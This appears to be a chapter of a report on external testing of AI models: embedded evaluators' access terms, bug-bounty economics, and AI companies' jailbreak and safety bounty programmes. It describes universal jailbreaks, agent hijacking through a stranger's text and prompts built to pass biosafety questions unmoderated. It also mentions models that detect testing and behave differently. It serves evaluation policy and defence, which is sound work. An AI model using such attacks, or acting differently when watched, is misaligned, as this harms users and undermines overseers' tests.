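The elicitation gap is a more lasting problem for open-weight models. A developer can restrict or withdraw a closed model that turns out to be more dangerous than expected, but people who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep improving the harness and fine-tuning the model for years. A developer deciding whether to publish the weights should therefore consider what the model could do with later methods, which today's tests can't fully show. Researchers who discover a dangerous capability after publication can still warn defenders and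 influence the next release.

Open weights make the research easier because outsiders can remove the safeguards, fine-tune the model and study its internals without asking anyone. The list of evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks METR's three 2025 studies of DeepSeek and Qwen models as having "no company involvement" and lists its studies of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 as partnerships.

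### What capability studies need

To judge whether a model has a dangerous capability, researchers need to know whether its instructions would work, whereas they can recognize a jailbreak by seeing that the model gave a forbidden answer, even if they can't tell whether the answer is correct. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside assessments of GPT-5 that covered offensive hacking and the feasibility of the model's plans for laboratory work. Only people with experience in those fields could judge the results reliably.

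To test whether a model helps people, researchers also need a comparison group that works without it. Suppose 9 of 30 novices complete a laboratory task with a model's help, and 6 of 30 complete it with only the internet. The difference is 10 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −12 to +32, so the model may have had no effect or even made the novices less likely to succeed. The researchers would need about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and few volunteer researchers could organise a study that large.

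Safeguards also make capabilities harder to measure. A model that refuses a task scores zero, just like a model that can't do it. An outsider can try to jailbreak the model first, but if it then does badly, the outsider still doesn't know whether the model lacks the ability or the jailbreak only partly worked. Testing a version without safeguards removes this doubt, but developers have good reasons not to give one to everyone who asks.

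Some models recognise when someone is testing them and may behave differently, which is another source of error that access to their raw reasoning can reveal. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in those months in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models along with this reasoning.

The computing needed for testing also costs money. The UK institute has let models use 100 million tokens in a single run of its simulated network attacks. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, one run of that length would cost $500, and ten runs on each of ten models would cost $50,000.

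### Embedded evaluators

Some outside groups now get much closer access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, described assessments by four organisations: METR; the nonprofit lab Transluce; Apollo Research, which studies whether models work against their developers' intentions; and Goodfire, a company that analyses models' internals.

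The terms differ considerably. Anthropic's terms, as given below, come from EconoTimes, and OpenAI's come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the statements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Who | Access | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | The released product, with its safeguards | What they find, without sending the developer a draft |
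| METR at Anthropic | Six staff on site, with internal tools and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Its findings, which Anthropic can't veto. Anthropic can require redactions within set categories and decides what falls into them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected released and unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
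| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests | Results on released models only. OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information |

Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

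In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators employee-level access. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to that, and safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's new safety programme falls far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

METR's work at Anthropic shows what closer access can achieve. From August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research, drawing on about fifteen interviews and internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave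 figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR was more worried than Anthropic on one point. It thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a conclusion an ordinary user could not have reached by prompting Claude.

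METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take much of the argument on trust. For this study, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just information in the set categories it described in October. METR could state its main conclusions freely and tell readers where they rested on redacted material.

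Embedded evaluators also study different things from jailbreak hunters. OpenAI's assessors will focus on models during training and internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise at these stages, long before release, so tests of the finished model come too late. Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is closer to ordinary red teaming because it includes attacking models and testing their safeguards (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

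These evaluators are external in the sense that the developer doesn't employ them, and METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies for this work. But in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it.

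The most serious problem is that METR has access to Anthropic only by invitation, whereas the bank examiners to whom Anthropic compares its evaluators have a legal right to enter a bank. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which is good evidence of editorial independence, but one disagreement can't show what would happen if a finding threatened a major launch. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators' funding, access and independence. For now, these evaluators write as outsiders but depend on the developer for their evidence. Anyone with an account can try to repeat a jailbreak found by an ordinary user, but nobody outside can check METR's estimate against the redacted data.

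## What software bug markets show about paying for flaws

Embedded evaluators need a developer's invitation, and most people who test AI models never get one. Software companies have long recruited outside testers by paying for the flaws they find. Netscape, which made an early web browser, pioneered this practice, known as a bug bounty, in 1995, and in 2016 the Pentagon invited hackers to attack its systems for a reward. These programmes have long records of who takes part, what higher rewards achieve and how often two people find the same flaw. Nobody has comparable records for jailbreaks, so the software evidence is valuable, but each finding applies only if jailbreaks share the feature of software that produced it.

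### Who buys software flaws

Someone who finds a flaw in a program can report it to the developer for a bounty or, if the flaw is valuable enough, sell it to a broker. Large companies such as Google, Apple and Microsoft run their own bounties. Google paid 632 people from 68 countries in 2023, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025). Many other companies use a platform such as HackerOne, which hosts their programmes and recruits bug hunters. *100 bug researchers, $32 million! HackerOne* (Red Hot Cyber, 2025) reports that hunters on HackerOne earned $81 million in 12 months, 13% more than the year before, from over 1,950 programmes.

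Brokers buy working exploits and resell them, mostly to governments, though some sellers deal with criminals. Wang and colleagues note that brokers tend to offer far more money than bounty programmes do but want only a narrow selection of bugs.

| Buyer | Typical payment | Top advertised price |
|---|---|---|
| Companies on HackerOne, around 2020 | $800 (median) | Varies by company |
| Google's main programme, second half of 2024 | $4,175 (average) | $101,010 |
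| The broker Zerodium, 2019 | Not public | $2.5 million, for taking over an Android phone without any action by its owner |
| The broker Crowdfense, 2024 | Not public | $5 million to $7 million, for an iPhone exploit |

Most hunters never find a flaw that a broker would want, so they don't choose between the two markets. They may have a real choice with some kinds of flaw. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, suspects that hunters report fewer flaws in industries where criminals can easily turn a flaw into money. Consistent with this, Sridhar and Ng (2021) found in *Hacking for good* that financial companies on HackerOne received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in most other industries, when the typical programme received four. The gap is not statistically significant at the usual threshold, and these companies may simply have better security.

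A broker's customer pays for secrecy, because an exploit loses most of its value once the developer learns of it and issues a fix. A phone exploit runs on the victim's device, where the developer may not see it for years. A jailbreak of a model like Claude runs on the developer's own servers every time someone uses it, so staff can notice it and retrain a filter. Developers can't fix a jailbreak in copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, but a buyer could fine-tune the safeguards away instead of buying one. Hobbyists also post jailbreaks for free. AI developers therefore probably face less competition from brokers for flaws than Google does, except perhaps for a universal jailbreak that a criminal needs only once.

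### What companies get for their money

The first large study of bounties, *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013), covered two browsers over three years. Google had spent about $580,000 on 501 bounties for Chrome, or roughly $1,160 each, and Mozilla had spent about $570,000 on 190 bounties for Firefox, or roughly $3,000 each. Bounty hunters found 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

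Each programme cost about $190,000 a year, and Finifter and colleagues judged that both compared well with hiring full-time security researchers. SecurityWeek reported their estimate that the programmes were two to hundreds of times more cost-effective. Bounties look so cheap partly because hunters are not paid for failed searches. Most people who earned a reward earned only one, and few could have lived on the income.

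A later study of HackerOne and its competitor Bugcrowd, which Sridhar and Ng summarise, put the average cost of a programme at $85,000 a year for 156 distinct vulnerabilities, or about $545 each. That figure excludes platform fees and the staff time spent sifting reports. The omission matters more now than it did in 2020 because anyone can generate a plausible report in seconds.

Like software companies, AI developers can pay researchers only when they succeed, and so get many hours of searching for little money. Anthropic paid $95,000 in its first bounty for its classifiers and got an estimated 4,720 hours of work, or about $20 an hour. But a low hourly price is a poor measure of value if the company's own staff would have found the same flaws.

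Outside bug hunters find different flaws in browsers than internal teams do. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) analysed 25,358 valid security reports for Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, and 6,066 for Firefox. Outsiders and internal teams differed significantly in the types of weakness they reported, the components they examined and the severity of what they found. In Chromium, for example, employees most often reported errors in which a program reads or writes outside its assigned memory, while outsiders most often reported code that uses memory the program has already released.

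Bug bounty programmes benefit from the variety of skills among hunters. The same seems true of jailbreaks, since most of the widely effective kinds of attack in Dziemian and colleagues' contest each came from a single person. Still, a few prolific hunters find many of the bugs. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) calculates from HackerOne and Facebook data that the 7% of participants with ten or more bugs earned 1,622 bounties, against 2,523 for everyone else. A programme could lose a large share of its reports if a few dozen of these people left.

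### How hunters respond to higher rewards

Economists use elasticity to measure how strongly output responds to price. It is the percentage change in output divided by the percentage change in price. If a company raises its bounties by 100% and receives 20% more valid reports, the elasticity is 0.2.

An early estimate suggested that bug hunters care a lot about money. Zhao, Grossklags and Liu (2015), in *An Empirical Study of Web Vulnerability Discovery Ecosystems*, collected public data from HackerOne and the now-closed Chinese platform Wooyun, and found that HackerOne programmes with higher rewards received more reports. *The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs* reports that an extra $100 in expected reward went with about three more vulnerabilities a month. But companies that pay more may also have more software to attack, or treat hunters better. Money wasn't the only motive even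 in this data, since hunters contributed many reports to programmes that paid nothing, as Penn State's *IST researchers aim to help companies fortify cyber defenses* notes.

Sridhar and Ng had much better data, with over 50,000 valid reports to public and private programmes on HackerOne between August 2014 and January 2020. They estimated an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2. The median programme paid $367 per bounty and received four valid reports a month. Doubling its bounty would bring in about half an extra report a month, compared with about eleven using Zhao's figure.

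The low estimate is more believable, but probably somewhat too low. Sridhar and Ng acknowledge that they couldn't control for how serious the bugs were. They used statistical methods to separate cause from effect for the number of new programmes and for companies' response times, but not for the bounty. If companies raise their bounties when reports decline, higher pay will coincide with fewer reports and look less effective than it is. Ng also worked at HackerOne, which benefits from the conclusion that companies with small budgets can run useful programmes.

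A reward increase at Google came closer to an experiment. In July 2024 the company raised rewards in its main bounty programme for the first time in about a decade. The maximum for Tier 0, the systems where a flaw would have global impact, rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for Tier 3, the lowest tier, stayed the same. Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after.

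| Bugs | Per month before | Per month after | Average payment before | Average payment after | Elasticity (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | $1,507 | $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| Tier 0 | 0.33 | 3.33 | $7,417 | $16,626 | 7.2 (2.2 to 32.4) |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 5.7 | $5,064 | $11,567 | 2.2 (0.7 to 9.0) |

The overall elasticity is close to Sridhar and Ng's estimate, which is reassuring because the two studies used different data and methods. By these averages, Google's monthly spending rose from about $53,000 to $202,000, so each of the 13 additional bugs cost about $11,500. For Tier 0 alone, each additional bug cost about $17,600, which looks like good value for a flaw in a system with global impact.

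The Tier 0 result is based on few bugs, about six before the change and 20 after, so the true elasticity could be a third of the estimate or several times larger than it. The response was also specific to the targets whose rewards had risen most. Across all targets, bugs that Google's reviewers rated high or critical in severity had an elasticity of only 0.26. The higher rewards seem to have changed where hunters looked more than they increased the severity of the bugs found.

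The overall figure is harder to interpret because Google also launched a separate programme in October 2024 for its cloud products, which had supplied about 40% of the bugs. When Wang and colleagues removed cloud bugs from the data, the rise in the total disappeared, but the rise in Tier 0 bugs and exceptional reports remained. Two Google programmes whose reward tables stayed the same showed no significant change.

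The higher rewards attracted a few very productive newcomers, though not noticeably more newcomers overall, and existing hunters found more Tier 0 bugs than before. This fits what HackerOne's programme managers told Sridhar and Ng, that beginners want exposure and barely react to the size of the reward, while the best hunters have other options.

The lesson for AI developers is to pay more for the most dangerous jailbreaks, but that depends on hunters being able to aim for them. A Google hunter can look up which systems are in Tier 0 before starting work. A jailbreak hunter can also choose a target, such as the biology safeguards, but can't know in advance whether a technique will be narrow or universal. Anthropic shifted rewards towards universal jailbreaks partway through its later bounty, but it also changed the questions and the classifiers, so nobody can isolate the effect of the new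 rewards.

### Why hunters move to new programmes

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne and found that most received a burst of reports within weeks of launch. The rate then fell roughly as 1/t<sup>0.4</sup>, where t is the time since launch. By this formula, a programme receives about a fifth as many reports in its 52nd week as in its first.

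Maillart and colleagues explain the decline by estimating a single hunter's expected payoff. For a hunter who finds k bugs in one programme, the total reward grows as k<sup>1.40</sup>, because later bugs pay more, but the chance of finding that many falls as k<sup>−1.85</sup>. Multiplying the two gives an expected payoff that falls as k<sup>−0.45</sup>, so the expected payoff at the tenth bug is about 35% of that at the first. If the hunter works across all programmes instead, the expected payoff rises slightly, as k<sup>0.19</sup>, so it makes sense to find the bugs that suit one's skills and then move to another programme.

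A company therefore gains more from recruiting new hunters than from keeping existing ones active. In the data, a programme with twice as many hunters found about 2.1 times as many bugs. This is a correlation, and a programme with more bugs to find would also attract more hunters.

New programmes may also draw hunters away from old ones. In Maillart and colleagues' simplest model, each programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. Sridhar and Ng found no significant effect in their larger dataset. They included private programmes, whose invited hunters are a more stable group, and this explains the difference better than their own suggestion that the earlier result might be biased because companies join the platform when existing programmes are receiving many reports. That bias would make new launches coincide with more reports,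 not fewer.

Jailbreak hunters have even more reason than software bug hunters to move to new targets, because many jailbreaks work on other models with few changes, while a bug hunter has to learn a new company's systems from scratch. A new model also attracts publicity, as Fable 5 did. Older models may get much less attention even while many people still use them.

The other half of the explanation, that each hunter runs out of ideas, has less support for AI. Attackers in Dziemian and colleagues' contest kept succeeding at a steady rate, perhaps because they could reuse a working approach, while a software hunter can sell each bug only once. The organizers of an AI bounty that pays for every variant of an attack could keep receiving reports for a long time without learning much from them.

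### Does fixing flaws use them up?

Older bounty programmes receive fewer reports. Sridhar and Ng estimate that a programme at the 75th percentile of age receives 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than one at the 25th, a large gap given a median of four. Hunters may have lost interest, or they may have found most of the bugs they could find. Security researchers have argued over the second possibility for two decades, because it determines whether paying for flaws makes anyone safer.

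Eric Rescorla concluded in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) that looking for software flaws might not be worth the effort. If a program contains a very large number of flaws, fixing a few dozen barely reduces an attacker's chance of finding another. Each fix also creates a risk, because attackers can study the patch, work out what it repaired and attack people who haven't installed it. Rescorla found no clear sign in public vulnerability records that the number of remaining flaws was shrinking.

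In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They tracked 15 versions over seven and a half years and separated the code present at the start from later additions. People reported flaws in the old code less and less often, so the number of remaining flaws seemed to be shrinking, but slowly. The median flaw in the old code lasted at least 2.6 years, and 62% of the flaws reported during the study had been there from the start.

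Rescorla's argument works only if an attacker is unlikely to find the same flaw a defender has just found. Researchers estimate that likelihood from the rediscovery rate, the share of flaws that a second person finds independently. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris measured it across several products in *Taking Stock* (2017). In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied exploits that their owners had kept secret. Atefi and colleagues add browser data and summarise two smaller estimates.

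| Study | Flaws | Share found independently by someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | About 180 in Microsoft's security bulletins | 7.7% |
| Finifter and colleagues | Chromium | 4.6% |
| Herr, Schneier and Morris | More than 4,300 in several products | 15% to 20% within a year |
| Ablon and Bogart | More than 200 kept secret by their owners | 5.7% within a year |
| Atefi and colleagues | Released versions of Chromium and Firefox | 8.6% and 9.3% |

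The figures differ partly because the studies measured different things. A flaw in a public bug tracker can be rediscovered only until the developer fixes it, and fixes took an average of 81 days for released versions of Chromium and 74 for Firefox. The rates would have been higher if the flaws had stayed open for a year. Ablon and Bogart's exploits stayed secret for much longer, but their owners had probably kept those that other people were unlikely to find. Ablon and Bogart could also count a rediscovery only when it became public, so they missed any that rival spies or criminals kept secret.

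A low rediscovery rate suggests that the total number of flaws is large. Suppose two teams search independently and each finds 100 flaws, six of which are the same. If all flaws are equally easy to find, the overlap suggests that the first team found about 6% of the total, so there would be about 1,700 flaws in all. The true number is probably larger, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

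Atefi and colleagues found evidence that browsers contain such a mixture of easy and hard-to-find flaws. Rediscoveries cluster in the first few days after the first report. After that, the chance of rediscovery is low and nearly constant, so some flaws can stay hidden for a very long time. Bounties can therefore remove the easy flaws, which unskilled attackers would also find, even though many others remain. Removing the easy flaws is a good reason to pay bounties, even if Rescorla was right about the other flaws.

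Attackers don't always use the kinds of flaws that outside bug hunters report. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had exploited. All the exploited Chromium flaws affected released versions, compared with 79% of those that hunters reported. In Firefox, attackers most often exploited a component that hunters rarely reported on. With so few exploited flaws, these differences are only a rough guide, but they suggest that companies should pay more for the kinds of flaws attackers use.

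HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* suggests that paying for better discovery tools may reduce attackers' stockpiles of software flaws more efficiently than paying bounties. This result comes from a market model built with researchers from MIT and Harvard, in which bounties helped most with less mature software. AI developers have already built discovery tools, such as OpenAI's automated attacker GPT-Red.

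The dispute assumes that people can count flaws and remove them one at a time. Two hunters can usually agree that they have found the same software bug, and a correct patch removes it for good. Whether two jailbreaks are the same depends on the definition. If every wording counts as a separate jailbreak, the supply is practically endless and rediscovery almost never happens. If a whole technique counts as one, rediscovery is common and a single retrained filter can block thousands of wordings. Counting by technique is more useful for safety. It also gives some support to the view that fixing flaws leaves fewer to find, since Anthropic's testers found serious flaws less often in its newer classifiers than in the oldest one.

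AI developers also replace their models faster than OpenBSD replaced its code. OpenBSD kept most of its code from version to version, so repairs accumulated. A new AI model has new weights, so repairs last only if the developer reuses the same training data and filters.

### How long a hidden flaw stays private

Suppose a government agency finds a flaw in a phone's operating system and keeps it secret to use for spying. If other people find 6% of such flaws each year, close to Ablon and Bogart's estimate, the flaw has a 94% chance of staying secret for one year and about an 83% chance (0.94<sup>3</sup>) of staying secret for three.

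Agencies and brokers usually hold more than one flaw. If they hold ten, the chance that all ten stay private for three years is 0.94<sup>30</sup>, or about 16%. The higher rediscovery estimates from Herr, Schneier and Morris would make that chance much lower.

| Rediscovered each year | One flaw stays private for three years | All ten flaws stay private for three years |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 83% | 16% |
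| 15% | 61% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 51% | 0.1% |

The calculation treats the yearly risk of discovery as constant and the same for every flaw. Easy flaws tend to turn up early, so one that has survived a year is probably hard to find, and is more likely than average to survive the next two. A flaw may also stop working without anyone finding it, for example when a programmer rewrites that part of the system.

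The same reasoning applies to a jailbreak that someone keeps secret, but nobody has measured the rate at which others find it. The rate is probably much higher for simple techniques, since millions of people can experiment with a chatbot and few can analyse a phone's operating system. At 6% a month instead of 6% a year, the chance of a jailbreak staying private for three years would be about 11%. Few models stay in use that long, so it matters more whether the jailbreak will work on the next model. Keeping a simple jailbreak secret does little to protect the public, because others will probably find it soon. Secrecy may protect people for longer when the technique took rare skill to find.

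### The flood of AI-written reports

The best evidence on how bug hunters respond to pay comes from before AI changed their work. Wang and colleagues ended their main analysis in December 2024 partly because AI tools for finding and reporting bugs spread widely in 2025. These tools help skilled hunters, but they also let unskilled people produce long, confidently worded reports about flaws that don't exist.

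The maintainers of curl, a free code library that billions of devices use to transfer data, were among the first to struggle with junk vulnerability reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20% of that year's reports were AI-generated junk and only about 5% described a real vulnerability, down from more than 15% in earlier years. Three or four members of the small security team reviewed each report, spending between half an hour and three hours on it.

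If three people each spend an hour on every report and 15% of reports are real, the team spends 20 hours checking reports for each real vulnerability. If only 5% are real, it spends 60 hours, while the bounty stays the same. Curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026, after paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, hoped this would remove the incentive to send junk reports.

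The elasticity estimates suggest that ending payments may work reasonably well. If serious hunters care little about price, a free project can stop paying and keep many of them, while people who send hundreds of generated reports in the hope of one payment would have nothing to gain. The best hunters respond most to money, however, so curl may lose some of the reports it most needs.

Mozilla kept paying for Firefox bugs, but its *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) announced in March that hunters would have to supply a simple, reproducible test case to earn a reward. Previously, Mozilla had also accepted reports that gave only enough information to alert it to a new vulnerability. The rule moves the work of checking from the company to the hunter. It may also exclude someone who has correctly spotted a dangerous weakness but can't demonstrate it.

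Closing a programme to the public is another way to reduce junk reports. Even before the AI boom, according to Sridhar and Ng, public programmes on HackerOne engaged 3.5 times as many hackers as private ones but received about ten times as many invalid reports. But a company that keeps out strangers also loses some of the variety that makes bounties worthwhile.

Companies have kept buying bugs despite the flood. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, says payouts rose 26% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, and grew faster still in the third quarter. She expects routine findings to earn less, because companies can find them with their own tools. In HackerOne's 2026 survey, 68% of hunters said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher bounties. Many now look for flaws in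 how a business works, such as a refund process that someone can abuse. HackerOne profits when companies keep paying for human hunters, so its optimism deserves some skepticism, but the payouts suggest the market isn't in decline.

AI systems are also a growing part of what hunters test. Sprague said the number of programmes covering AI products had doubled in two years, while valid reports of AI vulnerabilities had risen 222%. If both figures cover the same period, the average programme now receives about 60% more such reports than before.

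Mozilla's solution works only partly for jailbreaks. A developer can replay a submitted prompt automatically, several times if necessary, and reject it if the model refuses. This is often easier than reproducing a software bug, which may need a particular device or configuration. But while a crash proves that a browser has a bug, a chemist or biologist has to judge an answer about making a toxin, and their time is scarcer than a programmer's. Someone with an automated tool could also send a thousand working prompts that all rely on the same weakness, and a reproducibility test would accept them all.

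## What developers pay for jailbreaks

AI developers pay outside testers through three kinds of programme, and people often call all of them bug bounties. A security bounty pays for conventional flaws in a company's software, such as a bug that lets one customer read another's chats. A safety bounty pays for ways to make an AI system behave harmfully. In a prize contest, an organiser sets the tasks, opens them for a few weeks and divides a fixed sum among the most successful attackers.

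One programme may pay for a finding that another does not. Under rules dated May 2026, Anthropic's security bounty covers the company's infrastructure and code but not jailbreaks, harmful answers or hallucinations. Anthropic asks people to report those to a separate email address, and the rules include no promise of payment for such reports.

### What counts as a valid finding

Security bounties have the clearest rules for what qualifies for payment. Anthropic wants a working demonstration, with steps its staff can reproduce, and pays only the first person to report a flaw. If several flaws share an underlying cause, it pays one bounty for all of them.

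OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which opened to the public in March 2026, mostly covers harm done by the company's AI agents, and jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI pays, for example, for reports that a stranger's text can hijack a user's agent, or that an agent does something forbidden at scale on OpenAI's own website. It also pays for reports of ways to evade an account suspension. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and the company can take a specific step to fix them.

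OpenAI buys jailbreaks through private programmes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) asked for one prompt that would get answers to five biosafety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. The prompt had to work in the desktop version of Codex, the company's coding agent. Anthropic's 2024 programme also used a set number of harmful questions. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), the company would not accept a report that a model had given out credit card details once if nobody could repeat the result.

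Contest organisers build the targets themselves, so they can decide in advance what counts as a success. In a contest Gray Swan launched in October 2026, participants tried to hijack agents in simulated settings, and the company released new scenarios each week until 2 November.

### How the offers changed

OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from its first bug bounty, which it launched in April 2023. It offered $200 to $20,000 for security flaws and asked people to report safety problems through a separate form. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company's explanation that safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". That fairly describes most jailbreaks, but reports of them can still help a developer improve its filters.

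Anthropic already paid invited researchers for finding safety flaws in its released models, and in August 2024 it also offered to pay for universal jailbreaks of a safeguard it had not yet released. HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes rewards of up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk fields, including cybersecurity. The following May, Anthropic (2025) raised the maximum to $25,000 for a round that lasted only days and was limited to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

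Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had seen on social media, not only ones they had devised themselves. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the company didn't explicitly offer money for these reports. The critique puts Anthropic's more recent maximum payment at $35,000, for new techniques that get a model to give a set of harmful biology answers.

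On 9 July 2026, OpenAI made its temporary biology programme permanent and doubled the reward (OpenAI, 2026). The same month, after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks in the model. Quartz (2026) reported the plan as part of Anthropic's response to the dispute over the model. In its post, Anthropic invites researchers to submit jailbreaks for review but names no reward. The post also includes a draft scale of jailbreak severity, which could later be used to set rewards.

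| Date | Programme | What earns the top reward | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | OpenAI security bounty | An exceptional security flaw | $20,000 |
| August 2024 | Anthropic, by invitation | A new universal jailbreak in a high-risk field | $15,000 |
| 2025 | OpenAI security bounty | An exceptional critical security flaw | $100,000 |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, by invitation | A universal jailbreak for weapons questions | $25,000 |
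| March 2026 | OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, public | A harmful flaw in an agent or platform | $7,500 |
| April 2026 | OpenAI biology bounty, by application | The first prompt to clear all five questions | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI biology bounty, by application | A universal jailbreak for the biology questions | $50,000 |
| July 2026 | Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 | A cyber jailbreak | None stated |
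| November 2026 | OpenAI security bounty | An exceptional critical security flaw, with bonuses | $172,000 |

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google pays up to $20,000 for flaws in its AI products, according to the forum critique, but nothing for getting a model to produce forbidden content. The highest rewards are for attacks that make an AI system take a harmful action or leak private data. Google pays more for a flaw in Google Search than for the same flaw in NotebookLM, a research tool.

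Information on the other developers is older or less detailed. A mid-2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Meta limited its bounties to privacy and security problems, such as extracting a model's training data. xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI had no bounties for universal jailbreaks. These terms may have changed since. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* mentions that Microsoft had expanded its bounty programme to include AI, but does not say whether jailbreaks qualify.

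Companies may spend more on outside testing than their bounty rules list. Kahn reported that Meta and Google DeepMind, along with Anthropic and Reflection AI, helped fund the $300,000 in prizes for Gray Swan's October contest. An earlier contest in the same format, in spring 2025, offered $171,800, or less than $90 for each of its almost 2,000 participants and under $3 for each successful attack.

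### What companies have actually paid

Typical payments are far below the advertised maximums. OpenAI's security bounty rewarded 14 flaws on its first day, paying an average of $1,287.50 (Pringle, 2023, *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'*). By March 2026 it had rewarded 409 flaws (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*). A few days later, Quinn counted 417 and reported an average payment of $590.95 over the previous three months, when the maximum was $100,000.

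The Safety Bug Bounty has paid even less. Quinn found that OpenAI had rewarded two reports within days of the launch, at an average of $500. According to the later forum critique, it had rewarded six, with a recent average of $250, the programme's minimum. These figures do not cover OpenAI's separate biology bounty, for which the critique gives no payout figures.

The critique also dates the Safety Bug Bounty to July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it. A private trial could explain the gap, though the announcement doesn't mention one. The count of six dates from around the middle of 2026, when the biology reward was still $25,000, so the total may well have grown since. OpenAI's announcement gives no payout figures to check the count against.

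Six rewards could mean that OpenAI's agents are hard to hijack, which is the most likely explanation according to the critique, that few people know about the programme, or that OpenAI interprets its rules narrowly. The number of rejected reports would help distinguish these explanations. If OpenAI had received only a dozen reports, that would suggest that few people are looking, whereas two thousand would suggest that many reports were invalid or that OpenAI judged them very strictly.

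OpenAI hasn't announced whether anyone has won the full reward in its biology programme, and the confidentiality agreement would prevent a winner from saying so. Anthropic, by contrast, has disclosed what it paid in its first classifier bounty and its public demo.

### Why a security flaw can earn $172,000

In November 2026 OpenAI raised its rewards for security flaws. The midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also planning a security sprint with outside researchers.

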